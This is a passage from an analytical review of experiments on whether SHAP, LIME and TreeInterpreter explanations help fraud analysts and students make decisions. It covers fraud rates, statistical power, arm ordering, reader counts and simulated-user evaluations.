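The explanations look worse after the split. Analysts themselves spent 10 to 11 seconds longer with SHAP or TreeInterpreter than with the score alone, and 4 to 5 seconds longer than with no model. The reported times for these two explainers were shorter than for the data-only arm only because analysts escalated less often, and the score alone reduced escalations even more. LIME was the fastest of the three explainers to work with, though it had been the slowest in 2021.

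### House numbers and spare seconds

The placebo explanations produced much the same results as the real ones. PDR was 9.0 percent with random features and 9.7 percent with irrelevant ones, compared with 9.7 to 11.6 percent for the three real explainers. Analysts were also slower with irrelevant features than with the score alone (p = 0.08), by about as much as with the real explanations.

Recall may be an exception in the irrelevant arm, where analysts caught about 23 of 77 fraudulent payments, compared with 37 of 75 with the score alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues do not highlight this difference, but a standard test of two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.02. With seven arms and so many measures, one or two results like this would be likely even if the arms did not truly differ. The extra frauds missed were probably small, since PDR barely changed.

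The analysts took 11 seconds longer per decision and escalated more often with SHAP than with random features. The researchers suggest that the order of the explainers caused this. The analysts saw SHAP first and the placebos last, so they may have learned to ignore unhelpful explanations by the time they reached the placebos.

The split times point to a different reason. The analysts' own time was almost the same in both arms, 48 seconds with SHAP and 49 with random features. They escalated about 16 payments with SHAP and 6 with random features, and the ten extra escalations account for the whole difference. If the analysts had learned to skip the explanations, their own time should have fallen toward the 38 seconds they needed with the score alone. Instead, it was longest, at nearly 53 seconds, when they were looking at house numbers and cents.

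### More confident, with nothing to show for it

The analysts did notice the difference between real and placebo explanations. It showed in their ratings, where real explanations scored well.

| What the analysts saw | Sure of the decision, 5 out of 5 (%) | Information rated 4 or 5 out of 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 12 | 43 |
| Data and score | 24 | 54 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 27 | 64 |
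| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 33 | 60 |
| Data, score and LIME | 36 | 68 |

The rise in confidence over the score-only arm was statistically significant for LIME and TreeInterpreter, and the rise in information ratings was significant for all three explainers. In the placebo arms, which came last, confidence fell back to about the score-only level. Practice alone would not produce that pattern, so the content of the explanations must have had some effect on how the analysts felt, although practice could account for some of the earlier rise.

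Analysts escalated slightly more often with real explanations than with the score alone, though the difference was not significant. The researchers had predicted that greater confidence would lead to fewer escalations. Of the explainers, LIME made the analysts most confident, but they also lost the most money with it.

The ratings for placebo explanations predicted behaviour just as poorly. Analysts rated their information far lower with a placebo than with the data alone, although they had the same data plus the score. Analysts who really felt short of information would be expected to escalate more cases to a senior colleague, but they escalated less often with the placebos than in any other arm.

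Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that the analysts could tell a sensible explanation from a senseless one but could not use this to make better decisions. The analysts may also have had little need for the explanations. An analyst who has checked the address, the card and the order history may already know what a good explanation would tell her, and she can disregard a bad one. She would then rate the two very differently but make the same decision. Either way, if a bank or merchant chose its explainer by asking analysts how confident it made them, it would learn nothing about how much fraud they caught.

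### What the analysts said afterwards

In informal interviews, all three analysts said they had treated the payments as they would a client's and had tried to be both quick and accurate. One found the experiment much less stressful than real work because she had far fewer payments to get through in the time available.

The analysts also said that in their normal work, managers keep telling them what to aim for. One analyst may specialise in expensive orders or in a particular region, and the time allowed for a review is different on Black Friday than in an ordinary week. PDR cannot capture these instructions, because a fixed price for each kind of mistake is at best an average over them.

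The three used the explanations in different ways. One said they could point her to data worth a closer look, but how seriously she took them depended on whether they kept agreeing with her experience. Another stopped using them when they made no sense, and said she was much faster that way. The third read each explanation carefully and checked it against the data. She thought she would get faster if she came to trust them.

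At least some of the analysts seem to have verified the feature values in the explanations, and the researchers think this may account for some of the slowdown. Analysts might not bother to check these values on live payments, in which case the experiment overstates how much explanations would slow them down at work. The checking should also have made the explanations more likely to help, because a person who checks every line is more likely to find the one that matters, but correctness still did not improve.

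The analysts most wanted a reason to trust an explanation. They asked how accurate it had been on earlier payments and whether its reasons matched how they or their team usually decided. For an order flagged mainly because of mismatched addresses, the screen might show how many recent payments flagged for the same reason turned out to be fraudulent. A feature attribution does not include this information. It gives the address mismatch 120 points whether the model has been right about such mismatches 90% or 10% of the time.

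The analysts also complained that the explanation was one more component on a long page they had to scroll through. One wanted everything important for the decision in a single window, and the analysts suggested using the explanations to rearrange the page so that the relevant data came first. Explanations used this way might save reading time instead of adding to it, but neither experiment tested the idea.

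In live work, analysts also get regular feedback on their overall results and on particular payments they got wrong. Analysts in the experiment spent a short time in each arm and never learned how they had done, so they could not find out when to trust an explanation. Amarasinghe and colleagues propose a study in which analysts train with an explainer and receive a performance review before they begin the decisions that count.

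They also limit their conclusion to the kind of explanation they tested. Analysts might benefit more from a list of similar past payments or a statement of what would have to change to lower the score. Feature attributions may also work poorly in the review band.

### Trials since then

As of October 2026, no later controlled trial appears to have used a full team of professional payment fraud analysts. The closest is a 2026 study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, but most of its participants were not professionals. Much of the newer work on fraud review concerns large language models (LLMs), which can write explanations in sentences, but little of it measures the effect on analysts' decisions.

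Gabani (2026), in *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, reviewed 49 sources on language models in fraud detection, content moderation and related work. Of the 18 that dealt with fraud or investigations, only three contained evidence from people using the system. Most reported how well a model performed on stored data. The survey also found little on card fraud at banks. One author selected the sources, and the list was fixed in May 2026. The survey would not have included a trial of SHAP or LIME that involved no language model.

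A conference paper, *Explainable AI (XAI) Transparency for Financial Fraud Detection* (2025), reports larger benefits. In a user study on a simulated analyst dashboard, explanations reportedly made investigations 38 percent faster. The paper also reports that ranked SHAP features cut false-positive escalations by 12 percent. Its abstract does not state who the users were, how many took part or what the comparison was. Some of the model's inputs were principal components, which are mathematical combinations of the original data fields. An analyst can't look these up the way she can check a shipping address, so it is hard to see how a ranked list of such features would help her with a real payment.

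The most substantial recent test took place at JD.com, a Chinese online retailer, on a different kind of case. *SHERLOCK* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model analyses suspicious customers and orders, such as bulk purchases that may be for resale. In a live comparison, the company's experts reviewed some cases with the language model's written analysis and others with a standard text built from the most important features. Reviews took an average of 3.13 minutes with the written analysis and 15.24 minutes with the standard text. The paper's headline figure, a 387 percent rise in cases reviewed per day, expresses the same time saving.

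Both groups of experts had an explanation, so the test can show that one kind is quicker to use than another, but not that either is better than none. The main measure of quality was how often the experts accepted the analysis, which rose from 31 to 82 percent, but acceptance does not establish that an analysis is accurate. Lu and colleagues describe a plausible but wrong analysis in which a language model without knowledge of the business mistook 20 restaurant orders from one internet address for an automated attack. Orders like that commonly come from a campus or an office building. If an expert had accepted such an analysis after three minutes, it would have counted as a success on both speed and acceptance.

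## Why the two experiments disagree, and how much three analysts can show

Showing the score lowered the three analysts' accuracy by 11 points in 2021 and raised it by almost 6 points in the repeat, although the merchant and the model were the same. Explanations seemed to restore much of the lost accuracy in the first experiment but did not improve accuracy in the second.

Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the change to the design, especially the share of fraud and the share the analysts expected. The published results are detailed enough to check this. The calculations below appear in neither paper unless a source is named. They are approximate because they use rounded percentages and treat every decision as independent.

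The two experiments' findings on explanations are closer than the second team suggests. Amarasinghe and colleagues call the 2021 gain in accuracy over the score alone significant, but Jesus and colleagues themselves reported that it was "also not statistically significant". The main difference to explain is therefore why the score hurt in one experiment and helped in the other.

### Both experiments at the same fraud rate

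Half the payments in the 2021 experiment were fraudulent, compared with 15 percent in the repeat. The middle column below shows what the 2021 accuracy would have been if 15 percent of the payments had been fraudulent and the recall and false positive rates had stayed the same.

| What the analysts saw | 2021, as published (%) | 2021, at 15% fraud (%) | Repeat, as published (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
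| Data only | 62.0 | 77.0 | 76.6 |
| Data and score | 51.0 | 72.1 | 82.2 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6 | 80.5 | 83.2 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5 | 78.1 | 80.9 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7 | 79.5 | 81.9 |

The data-only arm drops from first place to fourth, and its new figure almost matches the one from the repeat. But approving every payment would be 85 percent accurate, which is still higher than any arm of either experiment. At this fraud rate, accuracy depends mostly on how few payments analysts decline. LIME has the highest figure in both right-hand columns, and of these five arms, analysts declined the fewest payments with LIME each time.

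Dollar costs give a different ranking. If payments were of equal size and the repeat's prices applied, the 2021 error rates at 15 percent fraud would give a PDR of 11.5 percent for SHAP, 11.6 for data only, 11.7 for LIME, 12.4 for TreeInterpreter and 13.8 for the score alone. Jesus and colleagues saw information from the model make analysts faster but less accurate. For SHAP and LIME, that trade-off depends on the artificial fraud rate.

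The score-only arm still comes last in the reweighted 2021 figures, 5 points behind the data-only arm, but in the repeat it is almost 6 points ahead of data only. The fraud rate therefore explains why data only beat the explanations in 2021, but not why the score-only arm did worse than data only in 2021 and better in the repeat.

That arm was small, and its published rates correspond to 26 of 104 fraudulent payments declined and 18 of 92 legitimate payments blocked. If the analysts had blocked 11 legitimate payments instead of 18, their false positive rate would have matched the repeat's 12 percent. Their accuracy at 15 percent fraud would then have been 78.6 percent, slightly higher than with data only, and the score would have appeared to help rather than hurt. The 95 percent interval for the difference between the two experiments' estimates of the score's effect runs from about 0 to 21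 points. If the true effect were the same in both, chance would produce a difference as large as the one observed about one time in twenty.

### Escalation

The repeat experiment counted every escalated payment as a correct decision, which favoured the data-only arm, where analysts escalated most. Excluding those payments widens the score arm's lead over the data-only arm from 5.6 to 6.7 points, so escalation can't explain why the result reversed.

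Counting escalated frauds as caught makes recall look better in the repeat than in 2021. Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) reexamined the repeat's data in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* and published enough detail to calculate how many frauds received each kind of decision. The three explainer arms contained 223 fraudulent payments, of which analysts declined 71 and escalated 15. The published recall of about 39 percent includes both groups, but analysts declined only 32 percent. In 2021, when they could not escalate payments, analysts declined 28 percent in the same three arms.

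The false positive rates were also similar, at just under 12 percent in 2021 and about 10 percent in the repeat. So the analysts behaved much the same in both experiments when they had explanations, although fraud was more than three times as common in the first.

### What the analysts expected

It is a little surprising that they behaved so similarly, because people usually change their standards when what they are looking for becomes rarer. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. Cancerous cells made up 25, 50 or 75 percent of the images in one experiment and 10, 50 or 90 percent in the other. As cancerous cells became more common, the students missed fewer of them but raised more false alarms. When only 10 percent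 of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51 percent of the cancerous cells.

The researchers told the students the percentage before each block. People can also learn it from feedback. In a field experiment with 290 users of a medical labelling app, Epping and colleagues kept the share of cancerous cells at 20 percent among the images that needed labels. They varied it only among the practice images mixed in, for which users learned the right answer. When half of the practice images showed cancerous cells, users missed fewer cancerous cells among the images that needed labels too, and again raised more false alarms.

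The fraud analysts had neither source of information. Neither paper mentions telling them what share of the payments was fraudulent. The repeat gave them no feedback during the trial, and the 2021 paper doesn't mention any. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier cell-sorting study in which novices and experts became more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, but only if they received feedback. So the analysts probably kept their usual standard for declining payments throughout the 2021 experiment. They declined between 19 and 25 percent of the payments in each arm, even though half were fraudulent.

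The researchers could have told the analysts the mix of cases in the test set. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* also used a test set in which half the cases were malignant, but the researchers told the people reading the scans, so that a wrong guess about the mix would not distort their judgement.

Wrong expectations would lower recall in every 2021 arm, which helps to explain why accuracy was so close to guessing. To explain why the score-only arm did worst, they would have to hurt performance more when a score is on screen. This could happen if analysts read the score as they have learned to at work, because they would then underestimate the chance of fraud and approve too many payments. Raising the share of fraud from 15 to 50 percent multiplies the odds that any given payment is fraudulent by 85/15, or 5.7. A score that means a 15 percent chance of fraud at work therefore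 means a 50 percent chance in the experiment, and one that means 30 percent at work means 71 percent.

Recall was lower in all four 2021 arms that showed a score (25 to 31 percent) than in the one that didn't (36 percent). The score may have reassured analysts too much, but then they should also have blocked fewer good customers. In the score-only arm they blocked more, so over-reassurance can explain at most the lower recall.

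### Practice, or one bad hour

In both experiments, analysts worked with the data alone first and then with the score added. Practice could therefore explain some of the improvement with the score in the repeat, but it would also have helped the score-only arm in 2021, where accuracy fell.

When an arm runs as a single block, unrelated events that day can also affect its results. The 2021 score-only stage took each analyst about an hour. If one of them was tired or kept getting interrupted, her mistakes would look like an effect of the score. The analysts agreed no more often than chance in that stage, which may be a hint of this, though that figure comes from only about 25 payments.

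The most likely explanation is that the 2021 score-only result was poor partly by chance and partly because the scores understated the risk in an artificial sample. If so, the repeat gives the better estimate of the score's effect, and explanations appeared to help in 2021 largely because they were compared with an unusually poor baseline.

### What 75 frauds can hide

In the repeat, recall for an arm of 500 payments depends only on the 75 or so that were fraudulent. Recall fell ten points with explanations, but the 95 percent interval runs from a fall of 23 points to a rise of 3. For 100 payments of $100 each, 15 of them fraudulent, a 23-point fall would cost the merchant about $1,035 and a 3-point rise would save $135, and the results are compatible with either.

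If one explainer really lowered recall from 49 to 39 percent, a test with 75 frauds in each arm would detect the drop about one time in four at the usual 5 percent significance level, and about one time in three at the looser 10 percent level that Amarasinghe and colleagues used. Recall would have to fall by about 22 points for the test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop, which is the usual target for statistical power.

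The number of frauds needed to detect a ten-point fall with 80 percent power is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.49 × 0.51 + 0.39 × 0.61) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 380 per arm

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. The middle term measures how much the two recall figures would vary by chance, and 0.10 is the difference to detect. At a fraud rate of 15 percent, getting 380 frauds requires about 2,550 payments per arm, five times as many as the repeat had. At the analysts' observed speeds, comparing one explainer with the score alone would take each of the three about 20 hours. Repeating all seven arms at that size would take each analyst about 76 hours.

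This helps justify the 2021 decision to make half the payments fraudulent. With that mix, 760 payments per arm would be enough. Medical researchers use extra positive cases for the same reason. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* describes a study with 17 readers and 500 cases, half of them malignant. Adding positive cases lets a study measure recall with fewer cases in total, provided the readers don't change their standards and nobody treats the resulting accuracy as an estimate of accuracy at work.

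The dollar figures are no more precise than the recall figures. Martin and colleagues' 90 percent intervals for the analysts' PDR were 6.8 to 11.2 percent with the score alone and 7.8 to 11.6 percent with SHAP. Combining the two gives an interval for the difference from 2.4 points better with SHAP to 3.4 points worse, so SHAP could be cutting the merchant's losses by a quarter or raising them by more than a third.

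Amarasinghe and colleagues report the power of their tests only for decision time. They left out PDR because no difference in it was statistically significant. But readers most need to know the power for PDR, because a nonsignificant result is weak evidence of no effect if the test had little chance of finding one. The slower decisions with SHAP and TreeInterpreter are a firmer result, although those times include the escalation penalty. The repeat experiment shows that large benefits to correctness are unlikely, but moderate harm remains quite possible.

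### One order for every analyst

All the analysts in the repeat experiment worked through the arms in the same order, so any difference between two arms mixes the effect of the screen with the effect of when the analysts used it. Analysts get quicker with practice, but they can also get tired or bored, or start approving most of what they see.

Something like that may have happened. The analysts approved 72 percent of payments with the data alone, 81 percent with the score, 83, 82 and 85 percent in the explainer arms, and 86 percent in each of the two placebo arms, which came last. Apart from one small dip, the approval rate rose throughout the experiment.

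The share of fraud that the analysts declined themselves shows a clearer break. Based on the published decline and false positive rates, they declined roughly 45 percent of fraud in each of the first two arms and between 30 and 35 percent in each of the five later arms, whether the screen showed SHAP values or house numbers. The content of the explanations therefore doesn't seem to have caused the drop. Perhaps any additional box distracts analysts from the evidence of fraud, or perhaps they would have become more lenient by that point with nothing added to the screen. The experiment can't separate these possibilities because every arm with a box came after every arm without one.

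Martin and colleagues say the data included "warm-up" samples that an analysis could leave out. Dropping the first few payments of an arm removes the period when analysts learn fastest, but not a slow drift over thousands of payments.

A different schedule would have helped without giving the analysts more payments to review. One analyst could have started with SHAP, another with TreeInterpreter and the third with LIME, with all three then rotating in the same cycle so that each explainer came first, second and third once. Returning to the score-only screen near the end would have shown whether the analysts' performance had drifted in the meantime. The data-only arm is harder to move, because an analyst who has seen a few hundred scores may have learned what the model looks for and can't unlearn it.

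### What three analysts can stand for

The repeat experiment randomly assigned payments, rather than analysts, to its arms. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a similar design, in which a judge deciding whether to release defendants before trial received a risk score and a recommendation for randomly selected cases.

Random assignment makes the payments in different arms alike on average, but a particular draw can still be uneven. Martin and colleagues calculated what the fraud model's own decisions would have cost on the same payments. Its PDR was 10.2 percent on the TreeInterpreter payments, 10.9 on the SHAP payments, 13.3 on the score-only payments and 16.4 on the LIME payments. Both the analysts and the model therefore had their worst PDR on the LIME payments. But the analysts also did best relative to the model in that arm, with a PDR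 almost 5 points lower. The intervals are too wide to rank LIME first, but this is a further reason to discount its last place.

Even if the payments were perfectly matched, the comparison would only show how these three analysts decide. Radiologists often test a new kind of scan on a handful of doctors, so they have worked out the statistics of this problem. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, distinguish between treating the readers, the doctors who interpret the scans, as fixed and treating them as random. If readers are treated as fixed, the conclusion applies to new cases judged by the same readers. Treating them as random extends it to other readers too, but the analysis then has to account for how much readers differ. They recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for a conclusion about other readers. With fewer, they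 advise researchers to limit the conclusion to the readers in the study.

More cases can't make up for too few readers. In an example based on heart scans, Hillis and Schartz calculate how large a study must be to detect a modest difference between two types of scan with 80 percent power. Six readers would need 170 cases each, and five would need 213. With three readers, even 2,000 cases would not be enough.

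The same thing would happen with fraud analysts. Suppose that explanations help some analysts and hurt others, that the effect on recall has a standard deviation of 8 points across analysts, and that each analyst reviews so many payments that her own effect is known exactly. The average effect for three analysts then has a standard error of 8 ÷ √3, or 4.6 points. With so few analysts, a 95 percent interval extends 4.3 standard errors in each direction, or about 20 points. With six analysts, it would extend about 8 points in each direction.

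This can change conclusions in real studies. In *Evaluation of deep‐learning image reconstruction for chest CT examinations*, five observers rated the quality of scans. On two of the questions about full-dose scans, a new processing method scored significantly better than the old one when the researchers treated the observers as fixed, but not when they treated them as random.

Amarasinghe and colleagues partly address the concern about having only three analysts by using regressions, which rule out the possibility that a slow analyst skewed the results by reviewing more payments in one arm than in another. The regressions don't show that explanations affect all analysts in the same way. The interviews suggest that the effects differ, since one analyst disregarded explanations that made no sense to her while another checked every line. An average of their results may describe neither analyst,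 and it would change if a fourth analyst joined.

Their other answer is better. The three were all the analysts available for this deployment, so there was no wider group to sample from when asking whether this merchant should have shown its staff these explanations. Treating the analysts as fixed is right for that question, and the experiment gives useful evidence on it, though the small number of frauds and the order of the arms limit that evidence. The explanations slowed the whole team down and showed no sign of helping it catch more fraud, so the merchant would have little reason to add them.

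A bank with 200 analysts probably has newcomers, whereas all three analysts here were experienced. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that less experienced people might benefit more from explanations. The bank may also have a model that detects patterns its analysts can't see on screen, such as links between thousands of accounts. Analysts could then learn something new from an explanation, which apparently seldom happened here.

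The second experiment can't show whether the first one's result would hold elsewhere, because it changed the design but kept almost everything else the same. Both used one merchant's payments from autumn 2019 and one random forest. If another merchant's analysts, working with another model, also got slower without catching more fraud, that would be better evidence than another 3,500 payments reviewed by these three analysts.

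## Tests with students and simulated users in place of analysts

A trial large enough to show conclusively whether explanations help would take up weeks of fraud analysts' time, so researchers have also tested explanations on students and on machine-learning models trained to do the analyst's task.

Weerts and colleagues, from Eindhoven University of Technology and the Dutch bank Rabobank, published the student study in 2019, before both payment experiments. They tested whether SHAP explanations help people judge if an alert is correct. The 159 participants knew a little about explainable AI, and none of their tasks involved fraud. Participants always saw the model's score, so the study compares the score alone with the score plus an explanation.

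### Students judging income predictions

The first experiment used a random forest that predicted from five census facts whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The 102 undergraduates saw only cases where the model had predicted a high income, so each case was equivalent to an alert. They had to decide whether the model was right.

Each student judged ten cases twice, first without SHAP explanations and then with them. Their accuracy was 59 percent without the explanations and 61 percent with them, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.35).

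The published test results imply that the students changed about 136 of 978 answers, or one in seven, after seeing SHAP, about 74 from wrong to right and 62 from right to wrong. No group took a second look without SHAP, so some of these changes may have come from just seeing the case again. On the other hand, having already given an answer may have made students less willing to change it.

### Testing for "no meaningful difference"

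A p-value of 0.35 does not show that SHAP made no difference. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that a nonsignificant result can mean that no meaningful difference exists, or that the study was too small or its data too variable to detect one. An equivalence test can distinguish between these cases.

The researcher first decides how large a difference would have to be to matter. For lower back pain rated on a 100-millimetre scale, *Making 'null effects' informative* gives 9 millimetres, because patients start to say they feel "slightly better" at about that point. Weerts and colleagues chose 5 percentage points of accuracy. The researcher then usually runs two one-sided tests, a method Lakens (2017) explains for psychologists in *Equivalence Tests*. One checks whether the data rule out a loss of 5 points or more, and the other a gain of 5 points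 or more. If the data rule out both, the researcher can treat the two conditions as equivalent for practical purposes.

Both succeeded here. The reported test statistics are:

(difference + 0.05) ÷ standard error = 5.27

(difference − 0.05) ÷ standard error = −3.20

Solving the two equations gives a difference of about 1.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.2 points. (The published 59 and 61 percent are rounded.) Because the researchers ran several tests, they used a strict significance level of 0.005 for each, which corresponds to a 99 percent interval. That interval runs from about −2 to +4 points, within the 5-point margin on both sides.

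This is better evidence of no benefit than either payment experiment provides. The interval for SHAP's effect on the analysts' percent dollar regret was so wide that an equivalence test at the 5 percent level would pass only with a margin of more than 3.4 points.

The statistical test treats the students' 978 answers as independent, but each student gave about ten, and all the answers concerned the same ten cases. The true uncertainty is therefore probably larger, and other cases might give a different result. A 5-point margin would also be too wide for some fraud teams. At the prices in the second payment experiment, a merchant handling 100 payments of $100 each would save $400 from five fewer blocked customers and $1,500 from five fewer missed frauds.

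Weerts and colleagues tested mental effort in the same way. In a separate round, the students rated their effort on a 9-point scale for five cases without SHAP and five different cases with it. The averages were 4.74 without SHAP and 4.81 with it, and the difference passed an equivalence test with a margin of half a point. But the researchers had first excluded two SHAP cases because students found them significantly easier than the rest. If SHAP made those cases easy, excluding them removed the benefit the test was meant to detect.

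### Correcting the score by hand

After the tasks, the students discussed the cases in small groups and wrote 22 reports. They relied most on the facts of the case, then on the model's score. When the SHAP explanation made sense to them, they took it as a sign that the prediction was correct. Explanations rarely changed their initial view.

When a reason looked odd, participants typically adjusted the score. One group noticed that the model had lowered a person's score because of a capital gain. They argued that the score was too low, since people with investment profits tend to be better off.

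Such a correction helps only if the person knows more about that feature than the model does. The accuracy figures give little evidence that the students did. But the students wrote their reports afterwards, so the reports may not describe how they reached their answers.

### School grades and reasons that match intuition

Weerts and colleagues had predicted that SHAP would help only when its reasons were sensible, so in their second experiment they measured how sensible the reasons were. The new model used 13 facts to predict whether Portuguese secondary-school pupils would reach the pass grade in mathematics. In a pretest, 20 other students each judged 10 of 20 cases, marking whether each fact made the predicted result more likely, less likely or neither. The researchers compared these judgements with the SHAP values using a correlation that gave most weight to the largest contributions.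 SHAP agreed with the students on most cases, but the researchers set a low bar, counting any average correlation above 0.20 as strong agreement.

In the main experiment, 57 people, most of them graduate or PhD students in computer or data science, judged two sets of cases. One group saw the first set with SHAP and the second without it, and the other group saw the reverse. This crossover design tested every participant and every case under both conditions without anyone judging the same case twice.

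The researchers again found no significant effect of SHAP on accuracy, but the estimate is much less certain this time. For a case on which SHAP and intuition neither agreed nor disagreed, if participants got 60 percent right without SHAP, the 95 percent interval for their accuracy with it runs from 42 to 80 percent. They also found no sign that SHAP helped more when its reasons matched people's intuition.

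Participants tended to do worse on cases where the model's reasons looked more natural, with or without SHAP on screen. This result is based on only 14 cases, and its p-value of 0.026 missed the researchers' strict threshold. If the effect is real, it may be because people and the model were making the same mistakes.

Participants reported slightly more effort with SHAP, by 0.27 points on the 9-point scale, but the difference was not significant either. The 95 percent interval reaches 0.65, beyond the half-point margin from the first experiment, so the result doesn't support equivalence. The timing data did not meet the assumptions of the statistical test, and the researchers drew no conclusion about speed. This is a serious gap, because the clearest effects in the experiments with fraud analysts were on speed.

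Participants also gave a reason after each decision. In five of the 14 cases, those who had seen SHAP explanations mentioned a particular fact noticeably more often.

| Fact about the pupil | Mentioned without SHAP (%) | Mentioned with SHAP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of absences (first case) | 10 | 38 |
| Previous failures | 25 | 44 |
| Higher education | 6 | 30 |
| Number of absences (second case) | 10 | 36 |
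| Paid mathematics classes | 4 | 25 |

The researchers looked for the words whose frequency differed most between the conditions, so a few of these gaps could be chance. But they found no case where SHAP led people to ignore a fact that others used. As Weerts and colleagues had hoped, the explanations apparently drew attention to details people would have missed, but they did not make people's decisions more accurate.

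It is hard to say how far this carries over to fraud analysts. Students know something about incomes and school grades, but they haven't learned from experience, as analysts have, which address mismatches are harmless. Explanations could therefore help students more than analysts, because students have more to learn from them, or less, because students are worse at spotting a bad reason. The students had also studied machine learning and could read a SHAP chart more easily than many analysts.

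The number of facts matters more. A person can easily keep five facts in mind and can perhaps almost manage 13. The merchant's model had more than a hundred features, so the student experiments barely tested whether a shortlist helps when there are too many facts to remember.

### Showing past alerts and how they ended

The same three researchers also proposed showing analysts similar past cases with their known outcomes, so that an analyst can judge how far to trust the model on a new case (*Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts*, 2019). The analysts in the second payment experiment later asked for something very similar when they wanted to know how accurate an explanation had been on earlier payments.

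The system needs a definition of "similar" to retrieve the right cases. The researchers' new idea was to compare the explanations for two payments as well as the facts, because two orders for the same camera at the same price may have raised alerts for different reasons. The following invented example uses three of the camera order's contributions.

| Payment | Address mismatch | New card | Foreign internet address |
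|---|---|---|---|
| New alert: camera, $640 | +120 | +85 | +70 |
| Past alert: laptop, $1,900 | +110 | +90 | +60 |
| Past alert: camera, $640 | −20 | +85 | 0 |

A simple way to measure the distance between two explanations is to square the differences between their contributions, add the squares and take the square root. By this measure, the laptop order is 15 points from the new alert (√(10² + 5² + 10²)), and the earlier camera order is about 157 points away. The system would retrieve the laptop order, because the model flagged it for nearly the same reasons as the new alert.

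The researchers compared four distance functions using a simulated user, a formula that judges a new alert from the outcomes of the retrieved cases. They varied the number of cases from 1 to 500. The simulated user needed about 20 cases, and the method did worse on the census income data. It is plausible that it would need that many. If 70 percent of similar alerts are fraudulent, the share among five of them will typically be off by about 20 percentage points, and the share among 20 by about 10. With several hundred cases, the system may have to include alerts that aren't very similar.

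An analyst with a minute per payment has to look at 20 outcomes that a formula can weigh instantly. The method also needs reliable outcomes, which declined payments lack. If a display used analysts' past decisions for those payments instead, it could present their old mistakes as evidence.

Four fraud analysts at Rabobank tried the display and rated its usefulness at 5.64 out of 7. A second score of 5.96 appears to be for ease of use, although the paper labels it "perceived utility". The usability test recorded their opinions and did not measure whether they decided better or faster.

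### How a simulated user study works

The simulated user in the case-retrieval test followed a fixed formula. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) developed a more general method, called SimEvals (simulated evaluations), in which the simulated user learns the task.

The researcher collects many cases and records the right answer for each, along with everything a participant would see, including the explanation. She trains a machine-learning model to stand in for the participant, using some of the cases, and tests it on the rest. She then repeats the process with a different explanation, or with none. If the model does clearly better with one explanation than with another, that explanation contains more information useful for the task.

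Chen and colleagues compared simulated users with people on three tasks: predicting a model's output, judging whether the output would rise if one feature increased, and looking for an error in the data used to train a model. The human results for the first task came from an earlier study by Hase and Bansal. For each of the other two, the researchers recruited 80 people from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk, 20 per condition.

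| Task | Explanation | Stand-in correct (%) | People correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | None | 88.7 | 70.7 |
| | LIME | 100 | 81.9 |
| Effect of raising a feature | None | 60.3 | 48.6 |
| | SHAP | 64.9 | 41.4 |
| | LIME | 99.7 | 69.4 |
| Find the data error | None | 67.3 | 40.7 |
| | LIME | 75.9 | 48.0 |
| | SHAP | 100 | 67.4 |

Where the simulated user's accuracy rose a lot, people's accuracy rose too, but stayed much lower. Smaller differences were a less reliable guide to human results. On the second task, SHAP raised the simulated user's accuracy by almost 5 points, while people did 7 points worse with it, though their drop was not statistically significant. Chen and colleagues warn against using a simulated user's accuracy to predict human accuracy, and advise researchers to consider only statistically significant differences.

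LIME's weights almost provide the answer to the second task, because they approximate how the model's output changes when the features of a case change slightly. A positive weight usually means that raising the feature raises the output. SHAP values measure something else, so a contribution of +45 for the camera order's price doesn't mean that a higher price would raise the score further.

LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter add no facts about the buyer, so none reveals whether a payment is fraudulent. A simulation is therefore likely to show much smaller differences in fraud review than in tasks about the model itself.

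### The payment experiment with simulated analysts

Martin and colleagues applied the method to the second payment experiment. Their stand-in for the analysts was a random forest that received the payment data, the fraud model's score and the six-line explanation. They trained it on 1,000 payments, using labels that recorded whether each payment was actually fraudulent rather than what an analyst had decided. They tested it on the 500 payments that the analysts had reviewed with the same explainer. The baseline was another stand-in that received no explanations.

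| Explanation | Stand-in's PDR (%) | 90% interval | Analysts' PDR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7 | 4.7 to 12.7 | 9.2 |
| SHAP | 8.1 | 5.2 to 10.5 | 9.7 |
| TreeInterpreter | 7.1 | 5.4 to 8.7 | 10.0 |
| LIME | 10.3 | 6.1 to 13.1 | 11.6 |

No explainer clearly beat the baseline or another explainer. Martin and colleagues conclude that the simulation agrees with the analysts' results. But both studies were small, and they agree only in that neither found a significant difference. An equivalence test might well have been inconclusive for both. The averages don't match well either, since the simulated user did best with TreeInterpreter and the analysts did best with no explanation.

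The simulated user and the analysts both did worst with LIME, which Martin and colleagues mention as a further similarity. But the fraud model also did worst on the payments shown with LIME, so the cause may be the payments rather than LIME. The researchers could easily have tested the simulated user on the same 500 payments with and without the explanation, since it doesn't remember payments between tests, but they used a different set for the baseline.

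The researchers also wanted to make sure that the stand-in wasn't merely copying the score, and they take the fact that its PDR was lower than the fraud model's as evidence that it wasn't. But the baseline stand-in's PDR was 3.6 points below the fraud model's, a larger improvement than with SHAP or TreeInterpreter, so the improvement doesn't show that the stand-in used the explanations.

### Different decisions on the same payments

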